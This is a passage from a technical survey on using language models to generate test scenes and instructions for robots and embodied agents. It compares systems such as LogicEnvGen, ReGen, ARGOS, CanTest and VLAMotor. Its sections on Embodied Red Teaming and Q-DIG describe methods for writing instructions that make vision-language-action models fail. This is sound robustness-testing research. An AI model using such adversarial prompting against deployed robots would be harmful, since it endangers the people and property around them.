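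The model's estimates can't be real probabilities. In a set of 1,000 unfiltered ideas, the model gave 852 at least a 10% chance of appearing, and 826 of those weren't near-copies of earlier ideas. Even if every response contains five ideas, at most 50 different ideas can each have a 10% chance of appearing. Lingo and Chhajer acknowledge that the estimates aren't calibrated but consider their order reliable. Their own check offers little support for this, since the estimates barely correlated with how typical an idea was. The filter alone lowered the share of near-copies from 5.6% to 3.2%, based on two or three runs.

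They also keep a memory of accepted ideas and reject any new idea that is too similar to one of them. This reduced the share of near-copies to zero, which was almost inevitable because the filter and the measurement used the same similarity threshold. The rejection rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 is more informative. When the memory was used only to filter, the program rejected 30.1% of the model's ideas as repeats. When the prompt also listed recent ideas, overused topics, neglected categories and new approaches to try, the rate fell to 11.0% because the model itself produced fewer repeats.

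A memory makes the model vary what it writes, but not always in the ways a tester needs. If every kitchen so far has had an open cupboard, the model can avoid repeating itself by changing the tiles and leaving the cupboard open. The list of neglected categories doesn't solve this, because the model invents the categories as it goes, and a category that has never come up can't be on the list.

### A random number generator outside the model

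Testers who already know which attributes matter can have an ordinary program draw a value for each one, such as a closed door, dim light and a glass at the back of the counter, and put these values in the prompt. The model then fills in the rest of the scene. Guo and colleagues object that a model which relies on an outside generator hasn't really learned to sample, which matters for research on models but not for testers, who only need the right scenes.

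When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own sampling code, the code environment apparently started from the same seed each time, so separate calls kept producing the same values. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Asking the model to invent a seed moves the bias to the seed. It is safer to keep one random number generator running outside the model and pass its results into each prompt.

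The tester then knows the probabilities of the chosen attributes, which importance sampling requires, or can take the values from a covering array instead. Any attribute missing from the list, as wet floors might be, still follows the model's own distribution.

Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, split the work in a similar way for conversations. They trained a small network to draw a sequence of moves, such as a tutor's question followed by a student's confusion, and used a language model to write the words. In maths tutoring, the network's sequences were much closer to real ones (a divergence of 0.145) than those from a language model that wrote whole conversations (0.367). The network learned its probabilities from real conversations, so this result doesn't directly test a plain random number generator. They also scored the planned sequences without checking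 whether the language model followed them. A kitchen generator needs that check, because a model prompted to write a closed cupboard may still write an open one. If the program specifies closed cupboards in a quarter of scenes and the model writes open ones in a fifth of those, only 20% of all scenes will have closed cupboards.

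## Tests of scenes written by language models

Creating a scene for a robot involves many more choices than picking a digit or a coat colour, and the language model makes only some of them. Other programs then pick the 3D objects, move them until they fit, and discard scenes that fail a check. Any of these stages can remove a closed cupboard that the model specified, but they are unlikely to add one that it left out.

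### From a sentence to a simulated room

Holodeck, a system introduced in 2024, used GPT-4 to turn a short description into a furnished 3D environment. Many later systems work in a similar way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicEnvGen*, describe a typical sequence (they are a different team from the one behind VLATest):

1. The model draws up a room plan. It gives each room as a rectangle and chooses the doors and windows, including whether each one is open.
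2. It lists the objects, with a description, a size, a room and a state for each, such as a lamp that is switched off.
3. A program looks for each object in Objaverse, a library of 3D models. It uses CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a text fits a picture, and takes the best match.
4. The model states how the objects relate to each other, for example that the mug is on top of the counter and the chair is near the table. A rule-based check sends back contradictions, such as a pen that is both in a drawer and on a bed.
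5. A constraint solver looks for positions that satisfy these relations without letting objects collide or float.

Language models are bad at the last step, placing the objects. When Wang and colleagues had the model do this instead of the solver, its scenes passed an average of about 32% of physical checks, down from 100%. If the solver can't satisfy every relation, it drops the less important ones first, mostly those between decorative objects, so some of the clutter may not end up where the model specified.

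*SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) describes several newer systems. LayoutVLM combines a vision-language model with an optimiser that adjusts the positions of objects. Holodeck 2.0 also uses a vision-language model and lets people edit the scene, while OptiScene trains its model on people's preferences between layouts. *EmboMatrix* (Lei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has the model first draw up a tree that records which objects are on, under or inside others. On 140 tasks, the system produced a scene 71% of the time with the tree and 49% without it. A robot could carry out the task in 98% of the scenes produced with the tree, compared with 48% of those produced without it.

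These additions make the rooms more plausible and more often usable, but they don't ensure that a set of rooms includes the conditions that would require a robot to act differently.

### Scenes from decision trees

Wang and colleagues designed LogicEnvGen to vary exactly those conditions. They call the result logical diversity. Take all the variables that affect how the robot should do its task, and list the possible values of each. A condition is one variable with one value, such as "door: closed". If *C*_total is the set of all conditions and *C*_E the set of those that appear in at least one scene of the set *E*, then

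$$LD(E)=\frac{|C_E|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}$$

This is a form of coverage. Three door states and three light levels make six conditions, so a set of scenes with every light level but only open doors would score 4/6.

One example task is to tidy a living room. The robot should put any doll on the floor in a blue box and any other toy in a white one, and return a sofa pillow to its place. It should clean a stain with wet wipes if there are any, and otherwise with a mop. The language model splits the task into independent subtasks and writes a decision tree for each. The toy tree branches on whether there is a toy and then on what kind it is, so it has three paths. The pillow and stain trees have two paths each.

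Combining one path from each tree gives a trajectory, which describes one situation for the whole task. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 of them here. A selection algorithm first picks trajectories that have no path in common with those already picked, then adds others until every path has appeared. For this task LogicEnvGen built only three scenes:

| Scene | Toy on the floor | Pillow on the floor | Wet wipes |
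|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doll | No | No |
| 2 | Other toy | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | None | Yes | Yes |

In another example, the algorithm cuts 12 trajectories to four, as expected for two trees with three and four paths. Three trajectories can share no paths, and a fourth covers the remaining path in the larger tree.

To find out whether such scenes expose faults, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 household tasks and four robot policies for each. The policies are behaviour trees, explicit programs of conditions and actions. One policy per task is correct and the other three are deliberately faulty, which makes 150 faulty policies. The first kind of fault breaks the order of cause and effect, such as taking an apple from a refrigerator before opening it. In the second, the robot does something possible that doesn't achieve the goal, such as picking up a book it was supposed to clean. In the third, the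 policy lacks a branch, such as one for a room without wipes.

They compared LogicEnvGen with Holodeck, with another room generator called I-Design, and with two ways of prompting a model for varied scenes. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and for scenes that cover all situations. The other method, IFG, first samples a situation at a high temperature and then writes a scene for it at a lower one. With the language model DeepSeek-v3.2, the results were:

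| Method | Decision paths covered | Valid scenes | Faulty policies exposed | Simulation time per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 37.07% | 74.00% | 24.67% | 14.7 minutes |
| I-Design | 37.07% | 64.00% | 20.67% | 13.9 minutes |
| Step-by-step prompt | 73.08% | 84.48% | 66.00% | 35.9 minutes |
| IFG | 91.78% | 90.25% | 89.33% | 98.2 minutes |
| LogicEnvGen | 98.97% | 92.40% | 92.67% | 51.4 minutes |

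LogicEnvGen exposed 139 of the 150 faulty policies, IFG 134 and Holodeck 37. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, LogicEnvGen led IFG by only two policies. It had a clearer advantage over IFG in computing time, needing about half as much simulation.

### One scene against several

The simulation times suggest that the methods didn't produce equal numbers of scenes. The paper and its appendices don't give these numbers, but the results strongly suggest that Holodeck and I-Design made one scene per task. Their shares of valid scenes are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 scenes for 50 tasks. Their coverage was also exactly 37.07% with each of three different language models, which would be expected with one scene per task because a single scene always follows one path in each tree. In the living room, for example, a single scene covers three of the seven paths, or 43%, whatever it contains.

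If so, LogicEnvGen's simulation time corresponds to about three and a half scenes per task and IFG's to nearly seven. Much of Holodeck's deficit would then come from having fewer scenes. In the living-room task, three scenes drawn at random, with every path in a tree equally likely, would cover 80% of the paths on average. Nobody tested whether three Holodeck scenes would cover as many, and they might cover far fewer if Holodeck kept producing the same situation.

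In a fairer comparison, reported in an appendix, Holodeck received LogicEnvGen's trajectories as prompts. Holodeck's coverage rose to 87.92%, and it exposed 79.33% of the faulty policies. Most of the original gap disappears when Holodeck gets a list of situations and builds a scene for each. The rest comes partly from scenes that didn't follow the prompt, such as one that lacked a kebab the task required to be on a plate.

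Results on EMMOE-100, a set of 100 simpler household tasks, support the same interpretation. Most of these tasks, such as moving an apple from the table to the sofa, have no branches, so one scene is usually enough. Holodeck covered 92% of the paths and LogicEnvGen covered 99.67%. But Holodeck exposed only 72.67% of the faulty policies, because 79% of its scenes were valid. Multiplying its coverage by its share of valid scenes gives 72.7%, almost exactly its detection rate. The same calculation for the harder tasks gives 27%, close to the measured 24.67%.

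This makes sense if each planted fault lies on one path, because any valid scene that follows the path will then expose the fault. But fault detection in this benchmark is then close to a second measurement of coverage, so it is weak evidence that covering more paths would expose more of the faults in real robots.

### Faults that the benchmark leaves out

LogicEnvGen covers each path once, but not every combination of paths. The living-room task has 16 pairs of values from different trees, and the three scenes contain eight of them. None of the scenes has a pillow on the floor and no wipes. In that situation, a robot that mops before it picks up the pillow would soak the pillow, but it would pass all three tests. Six well-chosen scenes would cover every pair.

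When Wang and colleagues tested all the combinations, without the selection step, their method exposed 94.00% of the faulty policies, two more policies than with the selection step. This result doesn't show whether the selection step misses faults that depend on combinations, because the researchers made the faulty policies by altering individual parts of a correct one. The method also assumes that subtasks don't affect each other.

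The list of conditions has a similar weakness. Language models drafted the tasks and the decision trees that define full coverage, and people then checked them. If neither the models nor the people included a wet floor, a method could score 100% without testing one.

The task descriptions also reveal most of the conditions. A description similar to the living-room task above includes the sentence "There may be a book or a toy on the floor." The model mainly had to pick out such statements, and DeepSeek-V3 identified the uncertain factors correctly about 95% of the time. An instruction such as "put the cup away" doesn't indicate that the cupboard might be closed.

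The policies were also far simpler than a VLA. A text-based simulator ran the behaviour trees, so they never had to recognise or grip objects. IFG's scenes passed only 11% of the checks for collisions and room boundaries, but they exposed 89% of the faulty policies. Many of those scenes would have been useless for testing a robot with a camera and a gripper.

### Variety measured in words

Other studies measure variety without running faulty robots. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a behaviour, such as a car changing lanes, and has GPT-4o propose possible causes, such as making way for an ambulance, overtaking a slow truck or avoiding debris. GPT-4o then discards causes it judges implausible and adds objects that the simulator supports.

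Nguyen and colleagues measured diversity in two ways, both on written descriptions of the scenarios. The first compares their embeddings, and the second, Self-BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words they share. They subtracted both similarities from one, so higher numbers mean more variety:

| Source of driving scenarios | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU diversity |
|---|---|---|
| US government list of pre-crash situations | 0.138 | 0.435 |
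| Plain prompt, temperature 0 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Plain prompt, temperature 1 | 0.177 | 0.781 |
| ReGen | 0.227 | 0.738 |

The ReGen paper reports that ReGen consistently beat every alternative on both measures, but the plain prompt at temperature 1 scored higher on Self-BLEU. That difference is smaller than the spread between repeated samples, so the two are best treated as equal on Self-BLEU.

Similar wording can hide a difference that matters to a robot. "Put the mug in the open cupboard" and "put the mug in the closed cupboard" differ by one word, and their embeddings would probably be close. Scenes with different descriptions can also require the same action. ReGen's robot-arm scenes include opening a door to let a pet in and opening it to collect a delivery. The simulator can't make the pet walk, so the program places it outside the door, and the arm opens the door in both scenes. In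 total, 38 such environments reused ten goals that an earlier system had written.

Nguyen and colleagues compared driving scenes from ReGen with those from ChatScene, another generator based on a language model, in four traffic situations. They kept the behaviour of the other road users the same and changed only the context. ReGen's scenes were more diverse for every behaviour. They led to more collisions in one situation (83% against 70%), while the rates in the other three differed by two percentage points or less.

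A further experiment shows that a narrow set of scenes can overstate a model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues took 30 driving scenarios from each of three sources: two existing datasets and ReGen. They showed image sequences from these scenarios to models that process both images and text, and asked what the car should do. GPT-4o answered correctly for 87% of the scenarios from the first dataset, 90% from the second, and 63% from ReGen. The models tended to recommend slowing down, which was usually right in the first dataset because objects often appeared directly in the car's path. ReGen's scenarios more often required a lane change, which exposed this tendency. The models only answered questions, but a driving agent with the same tendency would also look good on the first dataset.

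In EmboMatrix, Lei and colleagues had a language model invent people who might live or work in a simulated building and act out conversations in which they asked a robot for help. GPT-4 graded the diversity of the resulting tasks at 8.42, compared with 4.70 for tasks that a model wrote directly. The grade covers only the tasks, not the scenes that the system then built for them.

The extra points are also hard to interpret. Seven of the ten example tasks that Lei and colleagues print for one building are for either Ms. Clara or Coach Alex. One is to bring yoga mats to the gym for Ms. Clara's class. One of the comparison tasks is to move a basketball from a rack to a mat. A grader may well find the yoga task more interesting, but both tasks require the robot to pick something up and put it down.

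Model graders may overlook repetition as well. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model and three people grade 108 written hazard scenarios from one to ten. The model's grades were about 1.5 points higher on average. On rare risks, the model and human grades differed most for step-by-step prompting, at 6.66 and 5.29. The people marked these scenarios down for repetition. One, about delivering hot water, mentioned the risk of slipping six times.

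### Where the skew could enter

None of these studies measured the skew in generated scenes, which would require leaving a condition out of the prompt and counting how often it appears. The systems' designs suggest several places where ordinary conditions could displace unusual ones, but the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

EmboMatrix prompts its model to arrange objects by "common sense". Lei and colleagues give the example of a small backpack, which is more likely to be on a table than on the floor. That rule is reasonable for making a room look normal, but a backpack on the floor would be a better test of a robot that has to drive past it. Chen and colleagues' results show that the prompt can affect how unusual the output is. People graded the rare risks in scenarios from their step-by-step prompt lower than those from a plain prompt (5.29 against 6.43). However, the step-by-step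 prompt asked for physical reasoning, so this result doesn't test the effect of asking for common sense.

Another possible source is the rooms that researchers use as examples. Some generators learn from 3D-FRONT, a collection of rooms by professional designers that was built by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. A bias towards tidy rooms seems more likely than one towards Western homes, since few designers would draw a kitchen with a pan on the floor, but none of these papers breaks the rooms down by region. The bias towards tidiness is also an inference, and it applies less directly to general language models, which learn mostly from text.

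OptiScene uses preference tuning, which could strengthen such a bias. If people slightly prefer familiar rooms, tuning can make unfamiliar ones very rare, as it can with unfamiliar words. These papers' descriptions of OptiScene don't include a count of rare layouts before and after tuning.

A plausibility checker could have the same effect after the model has finished. SceneCritic scores layouts using statistics from 3D-FRONT, from scans of real rooms and from annotated photographs. One of these statistics measures whether two objects *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict:

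$$\text{nPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information measures whether two objects appear together more or less often than expected by chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that out of 1,000 kitchens, 400 have a kettle, 500 have a mug and 300 have both. Only 200 would be expected by chance to have both, so the pair scores about 0.34. If 20 kitchens have a toy on the floor and four of those also have a kettle, compared with an expected eight, the pair scores about −0.13. A checker that rejected pairs with negative scores would remove every kitchen with both a kettle and a toy on the floor, even though a robot carrying boiling water should be tested in one.

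SceneCritic also checks whether objects have their usual size and face the usual way, and it flags objects that stand too close together even if they don't touch. Sengupta and colleagues designed it to judge how plausible a layout is, and they found that its scores matched human judgments much more closely than those of a model that scored pictures. That model gave the same room 75% when it was pictured from one side and 55% from another. If testers used SceneCritic's score to filter test scenes, it would penalise some unusual scenes along with the senseless ones. Sengupta and colleagues didn't measure how many useful test scenes such a filter would remove.

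ReGen failed on 12 of the 50 robot-arm scenes it attempted, mostly because they needed moving parts that the object library lacked, such as a shelf that the robot was supposed to open but whose 3D model did not open. The finished scenes therefore contain fewer things to open than the language model proposed. A tester who saw only those scenes might wrongly blame the language model for the shortage.

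A tester could separate these causes by counting the same condition after each step. For example, they could request 1,000 kitchens without mentioning the cupboard, then count the kitchens with a closed cupboard door in the model's draft, after the solver has run, and after the plausibility check. If the share fell from 10% to 2% at the last step, the plausibility check would be the cause. At LogicEnvGen's speed of about two and a half minutes per scene, the test would take less than two days on one graphics processor.

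### Listing the risks before the model writes

Testers can reduce the model's influence by choosing the unusual conditions for it. ARGOS does this for hazards in the home. It starts with an instruction, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing, and picks out risk factors, here the child and the delivery. It looks up each factor in a list of expert-written rules. The rules give the child attributes such as sudden sideways movement, and they give the delivery a need for stability. The program then prompts the language model with one, two or three factors to generate a hazard that they cause together.

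For the combination of a child and soup, the language model generated an accident in which a robot brakes hard to avoid the child and spills the soup on them. Neither factor alone would cause this accident, and a test that checked only for collisions would count the emergency stop as a success.

The program selects which factors appear together, so the model can't skip unusual combinations. Four factors produce 14 prompts, of which four contain one factor, six contain two and four contain three. Like a covering array, this method guarantees that every listed combination appears in a prompt. Chen and colleagues used it to expand 48 instructions into 365 hazard scenarios.

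People graded the rare risks in these scenarios at 7.26, compared with 6.43 for a plain prompt. If each method supplied a third of the 108 scenarios, that difference could easily be due to chance, given how widely the grades varied. The lead over step-by-step prompting (5.29) is more convincing. Chen and colleagues graded only text and didn't build the scenes or run a robot in them, so the results don't show how many failures the scenarios would cause. The program also can't include the attributes of a factor that the experts left out of the rules, however many combinations it tries.

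### Programs that draw the scenes

A language model can also write a program that generates scenes, instead of writing each scene itself. Scenic is a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program describes a whole distribution of scenes, and each run draws one of them. In plain words, a program of this kind for the kitchen might contain these lines:

- The door is open, ajar or closed, with a probability of one third each.
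- The lamp has any brightness between 5% and 100%.
- The mug is anywhere on the counter that the robot can reach.

ScenicNL has a language model write Scenic programs from police crash reports and correct them using the compiler's error messages. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026), the model only fills in a form. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report and its sketch, then enters the weather, road, vehicles and traffic violations. A fixed template turns the form into a Scenic program. Across 50 cases, 99% of the entries matched those made by hand.

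The program then varies details such as speed and distance. If the form lists a car's speed as 10 metres per second, the program might choose any speed from 8 to 12, and a starting distance might vary from 15 to 20 metres. Safa and colleagues drew 2,000 versions of each crash. The language model had to read each report only once, whereas LogicEnvGen, which takes two and a half minutes per scene, would need about three and a half days to write 2,000 scenes.

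A tester benefits more from having the probabilities written in the program. If the program closes the cupboard in 2% of scenes, the tester can change that to 50% by editing one number. The tester can also use the probabilities for importance sampling, as long as they account for any scenes that the program rejects as invalid.

The language model can still skew the scenes through the parts of the program that don't vary. If it writes that the door is open, every draw will have an open door. A person who designs a template can make the same mistake. The template that Safa and colleagues published lists only cars and trucks as road users, so someone would have to add pedestrians or cyclists to it. It also turns "daytime" into noon and "nighttime" into ten in the evening, so none of the 2,000 versions of a crash can have a low sun in the driver's eyes. However, anyone who reads the template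 can see this and change it.

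## Experiments that let the language model see how the agent fails

LogicEnvGen and similar systems write rooms without any information about the robot that will be tested in them. They would produce the same kitchens for a robot that can't open doors as for one that can. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, call this open-loop generation. In closed-loop generation, the robot's results influence the next scenes. A typical loop with a language model works like this:

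1. The model writes a batch of scenarios from a description of the task and the surroundings.
2. The agent attempts them in a simulator, and a program records what happened.
3. The program keeps the scenarios that went badly and adds them to the next prompt, sometimes with measurements from the runs.
4. The model writes variations on them, and the loop returns to step 2.

AFL++ has the same structure, but it varies its inputs by flipping bits and changing numbers. Random changes like these usually move a mug to another possible position, but they rarely turn a sentence into another valid sentence. A language model can rewrite the sentence instead.

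The loop also depends on how much the model sees. In Yeo and colleagues' prototype, GPT-4.1-mini looks at a map of the robot's path and reports the outcome and any concerns, such as passing too close to furniture. A near miss can guide the next change even if the robot reached its goal. The model then moves one object at a time to make the room harder to navigate. Yeo and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and report no baselines. They warn that language models often misjudge the spatial effect of a change, such as whether moving a sofa narrows a passage. For this reason, they had the model check a new picture after each move.

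Some systems use feedback without being closed-loop in this sense. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone tester in which a rule checker returns faulty mission files to the model and developers comment on the model's drafts. The flight results go into a report for the developers. Feedback from the checker and developers makes the scenarios more valid, but it doesn't steer the model towards ones in which the drone fails.

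### Instructions that robots fail to follow

The wording of the instruction is the simplest thing for a language model to vary. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) varied it in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, which they believe was the first study of its kind. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "turn_off_light", and asked it for instructions that would challenge the robot's understanding of language. The robot attempted each instruction, and the researchers added the ones it failed to the next prompt as examples to imitate.

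To keep the instructions varied, the program had GPT-4o write five sets each time and used the most diverse one, as measured by embeddings. The printed formula for diversity adds up similarities, so as written it would select the least varied set. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the measure as a distance.

One of the tested models, 3D-Diffuser, succeeded about 90% of the time with the CALVIN benchmark's original instructions and 53% with the new ones. On a second benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger on RLBench because its instructions are built from templates, so the robot had learned from very uniform wording. Instructions chosen to make 3D-Diffuser fail also lowered the success rate of another model, GR-1, so at least some of the difficulty was not specific to 3D-Diffuser.

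The new instructions had fewer word sequences in common than the benchmark's instructions, but their embeddings were about as similar. The loop therefore produced more ways of saying the same thing, as intended.

The rewritten instructions may not all have kept their original meaning. Only the picture and the task name in the prompt guarded against a change of task, and the simulator still checked for the original one. For example, the benchmark instruction "slide the pink block to the left" became "Move the pink block to the left side of the table." The original requires a push in one direction, while the new version names a destination. A robot could therefore follow the new instruction exactly and fail the check, or pass the check without following the new instruction. Testers could detect many such changes by showing people only the new instruction and having them pick the task from a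 list.

Q-DIG combines model-written instructions with quality diversity search. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) present it in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*. The team includes Bhatt and Nikolaidis, who worked on the joystick searches. Unlike Q-DEG, which varies the scene, Q-DIG varies the words of the instruction. Its grid helps the search keep different kinds of failure. For example, if a robot fails whenever a sentence is long, a search for failures alone can fill its prompt with long sentences. A grid with one feature for length and another for how the sentence names the object would also keep a short instruction with an unusual noun, even if the robot failed it less often.

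In one of Q-DIG's examples, a VLA carried out "push coke can" but failed at "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". Pressing down on the can from above would arguably also have satisfied the second instruction, but the robot missed the can altogether, so it failed under either reading. The project's web page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, describes the instructions as "challenging and human-like", but few people would talk to a kitchen robot this way. Srikanth and colleagues want to add such instructions to the robot's training demonstrations, where odd sentences may be useful. But the failure rate on these sentences wouldn't estimate how often a household robot misunderstands its owner.

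### People who cross the robot's path

People cause much of the difficulty in warehouse and office scenarios. *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents RVSG, a method developed with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics. RVSG tests a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator by generating human behaviour that makes the robot violate a written requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people.

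A vision-language model reads a labelled map covered with a grid of waypoints, where "E15" is the point in row E and column 15. It writes a short story about what the simulated people are doing, gives each person a task, turns the task into a series of waypoints, and checks the result for contradictions. Another program moves the people along these routes realistically.

After a run, the prompt can include the positions of the robot and the people at each moment and the smallest distance between them. If the robot passes E15 after eight seconds and a worker gets there after eleven, the model can start the worker a few metres closer and try again. It could not work out which way to change the route from "no collision" alone. The program also stores earlier scenarios and their results, and uses them to prompt the model for different scenarios.

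Wu and colleagues report that RVSG produced more effective violations than their baseline, with some diversity, and that the robot's behaviour varied more. The results also depended on the robot's route. However, RVSG expresses behaviour as waypoints, so if a worker in a story dropped a box or tripped over the robot, the simulation would leave that event out.

### Finding the first mistake

The model can learn from a collision count that the robot failed, but not why. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ARGOS, tried to supply the reason in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. Their tool, CanTest, tests agents that navigate scanned 3D buildings by following written instructions. A language model writes the instructions from lists of the rooms and objects in each building.

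CanTest has a separate oracle for each of four capabilities:

- For perception, it compares the objects the agent reports with those found by an image-labelling model.
- For memory, it compares what the agent recalls with a record of what was in view earlier.
- For planning, it compares the agent's intended route with one from a program that has the full map.
- For decision, it checks whether the agent's action follows its own plan.

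Suppose an agent mistakes a wardrobe for a door, remembers a door, and plans a route through it. Its memory and its plan are both wrong, but CanTest attributes the failure to perception because that error came first. It then gives the instruction a score that reflects both the failure and the underlying error. CanTest is more likely to choose higher-scoring instructions to modify next, either mildly to preserve the failure or aggressively to look for others.

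The following figures are average failure counts, summed over the three navigation agents tested. For this comparison, the baselines also received CanTest's oracles.

| Method | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 | 43 | 54 | 67 | 228 |
| BehAVExplor | 121 | 111 | 106 | 124 | 462 |
| VLATest | 158 | 131 | 126 | 161 | 576 |
| CanTest | 208 | 165 | 168 | 188 | 729 |

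CanTest found 23% to 34% more failures than the best baseline, depending on the agent. Its failures were spread across the four capabilities in nearly the same proportions as VLATest's, so the feedback didn't make the search concentrate on one capability. But the failures within a capability could still be repetitive. For example, the 208 perception failures could all be cases where the agent mistook a wardrobe for a door.

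Chen and colleagues also used the oracles to repair failed runs, and succeeded in 81% to 97% of cases. This is good evidence that the oracles' answers are usually correct, but weaker evidence that the attributions are correct, because a correct route from a program with the full map could rescue a run regardless of what first went wrong. The planning oracle may also penalise an agent for choosing a different but equally sensible route.

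### When 1,108 of 1,200 tests fail

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher failure rate: the robot failed in 1,108 of 1,200 tests, or 92%. The tests covered three VLAs and four tasks (picking up an object, moving one object to another, putting one on another, and putting one into another), with 100 tests for each combination of VLA and task.

VLAMotor generates its tests without a language model. It starts with random scenes from VLATest and examines the VLA's internal activations in each one. It prioritizes scenes far from the training examples, where the model's next action has little support in the training data, and then removes scenes that are close to each other. After a failure, a vision-language model analyzes the run and assembles a repair from 16 prepared skills, such as adjusting the gripper's width or approaching from another direction. If the repair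 works in simulation, the successful run becomes training data.

VLAMotor's selection accounts for only a small part of the high failure rate. On the two VLAs that VLATest supports, VLATest's random scenes caused failures in 669 of 800 tests (84%), compared with 723 of 800 (90%) for VLAMotor, so selection added about seven percentage points. The robots were weak at these tasks. For example, they succeeded once in 300 attempts at putting one object on top of another.

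Impossible scenes can't explain most of the failures. After training on the repaired runs, the three VLAs succeeded in 683 of 1,200 new tests, or 57%. If the new tests were as hard as the old ones, at most 43% of such scenes were impossible, and probably far fewer. On a real arm, the original π0.5 failed all 80 tests and the retrained version succeeded in 46. We can't tell much from the 80 failures about which scenes were difficult, because the original model might have failed every ordinary scene on that arm too. Only tests on ordinary scenes could rule that out.

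The number of different faults behind the 1,108 failures is harder to judge. VLAMotor's tests reached 82.7% on VLATest's measure of trajectory coverage, compared with 63.8% for random scenes, so they weren't all near-copies. But this measures how varied the tests are, and a single fault, such as a gripper that doesn't close properly, would cause failures in many different tests. If removing duplicates leaves too few scenes, VLAMotor also refills its list from the discarded ones, which can bring some duplicates back.

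When a robot fails in nearly every scene, its successes are more informative than its failures. Liao and colleagues attribute 58 of the 92 successes to ineffective scenes from VLATest. A developer might learn more by looking for what those scenes had in common.

### Feedback or the language model?

These loops replace random choice with a language model and also add feedback. Separating the two effects requires four generators, with and without a language model and with and without feedback. Feedback can help even without a language model. In Kanwal and colleagues' robot search, a small statistical predictor nearly doubled the failures of GR00T-N1.6.

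Karnik and colleagues compared a language model with and without feedback. On CALVIN, having GPT-4o rephrase the original instructions lowered 3D-Diffuser's success rate to 66.9%. Starting from only the task name lowered it further even without feedback, and adding feedback lowered it again. On RLBench they used no feedback, so the largest drop in the study, from 79% to 3%, came entirely from the language model's first attempts.

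In CanTest, removing either part of the feedback score reduced the number of failures found. This is evidence that feedback helps, but it doesn't show what the language model contributed, because the model wrote the instructions in every version. CanTest's two simplest baselines also differed widely. VLATest found two and a half times as many failures as the baseline called "Random", even though VLATest began as a random generator. How a baseline draws its tests may matter as much as whether a language model is used.

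*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* compares random generation without feedback to a language model with feedback. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model wrote layouts, a second criticised them, and the robot attempted each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded 45 times or fewer, or did badly on collisions or tiles visited, the program prompted for a similar layout. Otherwise, it prompted for a new kind.

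The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in two sets of random layouts, and less often in the language model's layouts, with 512 layouts per method. However, the model usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while random layouts had one to 20 tiles. If every tile carried the same independent risk of failure, a robot that averaged 82% success over routes of one to 20 tiles would succeed on about 68% of 20-tile routes. A random generator that always used 20 tiles might therefore have found many of the extra failures without a language model or feedback.

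### How a loop can copy its first failure

The same experiment gives the clearest sign of narrowing. The random layouts covered the floor evenly, while the language model tended to place obstacles along eight main directions and in patterns such as circles, arcs and T-junctions. Of the three layouts with the lowest rewards, one was a refined version of another, and both had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point.

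The rule for copying probably encouraged this, because it accepted any layout with 45 or fewer successes out of 50, and the robot averaged only 41 even in random layouts. The loop could therefore use much of its budget on variations of fairly ordinary layouts. The model's descriptions also suggest that it sometimes did not follow the goal. It described the refined layout as having fewer obstacles near the start, which was supposed to reduce crashes.

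Copying earlier failures can strongly distort a search. Suppose a robot has two equally common faults, A and B, and the prompt begins with one failure of each. Each new failure has the same type as a randomly chosen earlier one. By the time there are 100 failures, the number of type A is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. The chance that one type makes up at least 90 of them is about one in five, purely because of luck in the first few rounds. With independent draws, a split this uneven would almost never happen. A third fault missing from the first prompt would never appear.

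A real language model also adds its own ideas, so it wouldn't copy this faithfully. But those ideas may also be repetitive because of mode collapse. Showing the model one failure can then move it away from the scenes it generates most often, but showing it many similar failures can make it repeat those instead. CanTest's aggressive changes and RVSG's memory are meant to move the search elsewhere. A quality diversity grid does this more reliably, because an ordinary program selects which failures to keep and can put the least explored ones into the prompt.

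Testers could measure the effect by counting distinct failures as the loop runs. For example, they could compare the first 100 scenarios with the last 100 by the objects involved, where the robot went wrong, and which capability failed first. If the failure rate rises while the number of distinct failures falls, the loop is mostly finding the same failures again.

### Weaknesses written as code

A language model that is shown an agent's failures can also suggest their cause, and the suggestion is more useful if data can prove it wrong. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in WEDGE, a tool that generates training environments for agents that search simulated homes for an object. Its method of finding weaknesses would also work for generating tests.

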